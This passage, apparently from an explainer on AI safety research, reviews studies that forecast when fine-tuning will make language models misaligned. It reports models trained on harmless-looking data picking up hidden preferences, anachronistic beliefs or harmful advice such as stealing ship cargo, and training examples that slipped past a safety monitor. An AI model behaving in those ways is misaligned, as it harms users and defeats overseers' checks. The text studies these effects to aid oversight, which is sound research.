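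The forecasts also contain little information about the particular model. When Chen and colleagues compared different datasets for the same failure, reading the data raised the AUROC from 0.700 to 0.792. When they compared models and failures for the same dataset, reading it made no difference. They describe their system as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. That is an achievement, but it doesn't show which rule a given model will adopt.

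The forecasts also don't reliably identify which training examples cause misalignment. Chen and colleagues used them to choose 244 of 1,000 conversations to remove from a real training set. This reduced misalignment more than removing 244 at random for two models, but random removal worked better for GPT-4.1. They have no tested explanation for the GPT-4.1 result.

### When the data look harmless

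Some of the strangest results come from data that would look fine to a reader. Evans describes several to 80,000 Hours. Models trained to give birds their 19th-century names sometimes behaved as if they were living in the 19th century, naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention. This happened with only some models, and the researchers don't yet know why. In another experiment, a model that liked owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect was much stronger when both models came from the same original model, so the numbers probably don't contain a message that a reader could find.

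A forecaster that reads the data would find little useful information in the owl case, and one that mostly ignores differences between models would struggle with the bird case. Chen and colleagues' 32 datasets include no cases like these. Their harmful examples came from a language model instructed to show a particular failure, so each dataset contained a pattern to find, even though they kept only examples that an AI safety monitor had missed.

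A model can also learn a rule that extends beyond its training examples but not to every topic. Evans's group trained one on recipes that were normal unless they contained fish or seafood, in which case they included something poisonous. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. To foresee this, a forecaster would have to predict both that the model would give harmful advice and that this would spread from seafood to anything about the sea.

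### Forecasting a trained model from one answer

Forecasting is easier once the model exists, because researchers can generate as many examples of its behaviour as their resources allow. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained a "Behavior Forecaster" that takes a single prompt with the model's written reasoning and answer. It predicts how often the model would repeat the answer on reruns and how much removing each part of the prompt would change the answer.

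The second is a forecast of a counterfactual test, which scores each part of the prompt by how much less often the model gives the same answer when that part is removed. The researchers ran many of these tests and trained the forecaster on the results, and it learned to predict the scores without running the tests.

For one small model, Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster's predictions about removing parts of the prompt had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the true scores. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning without special training, reached 0.42 and 0.52. For repeated answers, the forecaster reached 0.74, compared with 0.22 for GPT-5.4 and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.6. The forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computing power.

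The results for unfamiliar data are more mixed. Levy and colleagues trained forecasters for another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on two datasets and tested them on a third, before and after brief extra training on that third dataset.

| New dataset | Removing parts of the prompt: before and after extra training | Repeating the answer: before and after extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 0.37, then 0.64 | 0.24, then 0.54 |
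| Logic puzzles | 0.45, then 0.66 | 0.01, then 0.44 |
| Maths problems | 0.65, then 0.85 | 0.12, then 0.19 |

Without extra training, the forecaster could not usefully predict repeated answers to logic puzzles. The extra training requires new tests of the model on the new kind of task, so an overseer would have to notice that the task had changed and run those tests.

Levy and colleagues conclude that written reasoning contains information about future behaviour that ordinary reading does not reveal. Their evidence supports this for predicting repeated answers, where removing the reasoning lowered the forecaster's correlation from 0.57 to 0.32. For predicting the effect of removing parts of the prompt, taking away the reasoning lowered the correlation only from 0.723 to 0.714, so the reasoning added almost nothing to the prompt and the answer.

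### Whether a forecast is enough

Even an accurate forecast doesn't tell an overseer what rule the system follows. Levy and colleagues reply that trust in an AI system rests on being able to forecast its behaviour, and that people value explanations largely because they help with this. They are right about many decisions. For example, if Ines has time to open 20 boxes a day, a list of the 20 most likely errors would be as useful to her as a theory of the system.

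A forecast is also easier to check than an explanation, because anyone can compare predictions with what happened and count the mistakes, but people often find a false explanation convincing.

But a trained forecaster can rely on shortcuts too. One trained on a few months of Ines's records might learn that errors happen on Mondays, and it would fail when the toy firm changed its delivery day. She would then have two systems whose rules she didn't know. She couldn't spot the problem by checking the forecaster's record, which would be good until the day of the change. If she knew about the tape, she could foresee the errors and perhaps prevent them by asking the toy firm to use brown tape.

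Forecasters are also limited by the tests they learn from. Levy and colleagues remove one part of the prompt at a time. When either of two cues is enough on its own, as with the red tape and the wine-glass sticker, removing just one changes nothing, so a forecaster trained on such tests would learn that neither matters.

Finally, researchers have to choose which failures to forecast. Chen and colleagues' system gives a probability for each of 16 failures that researchers had already named, but emergent misalignment was hard to forecast because hardly anyone had thought to ask about it. Chen and colleagues suggest using B, the dataset's strongest push towards any failure, to warn of failures that aren't on the list. They propose to test this by hiding some of the 16 failures during training and checking whether the forecaster still flags them.
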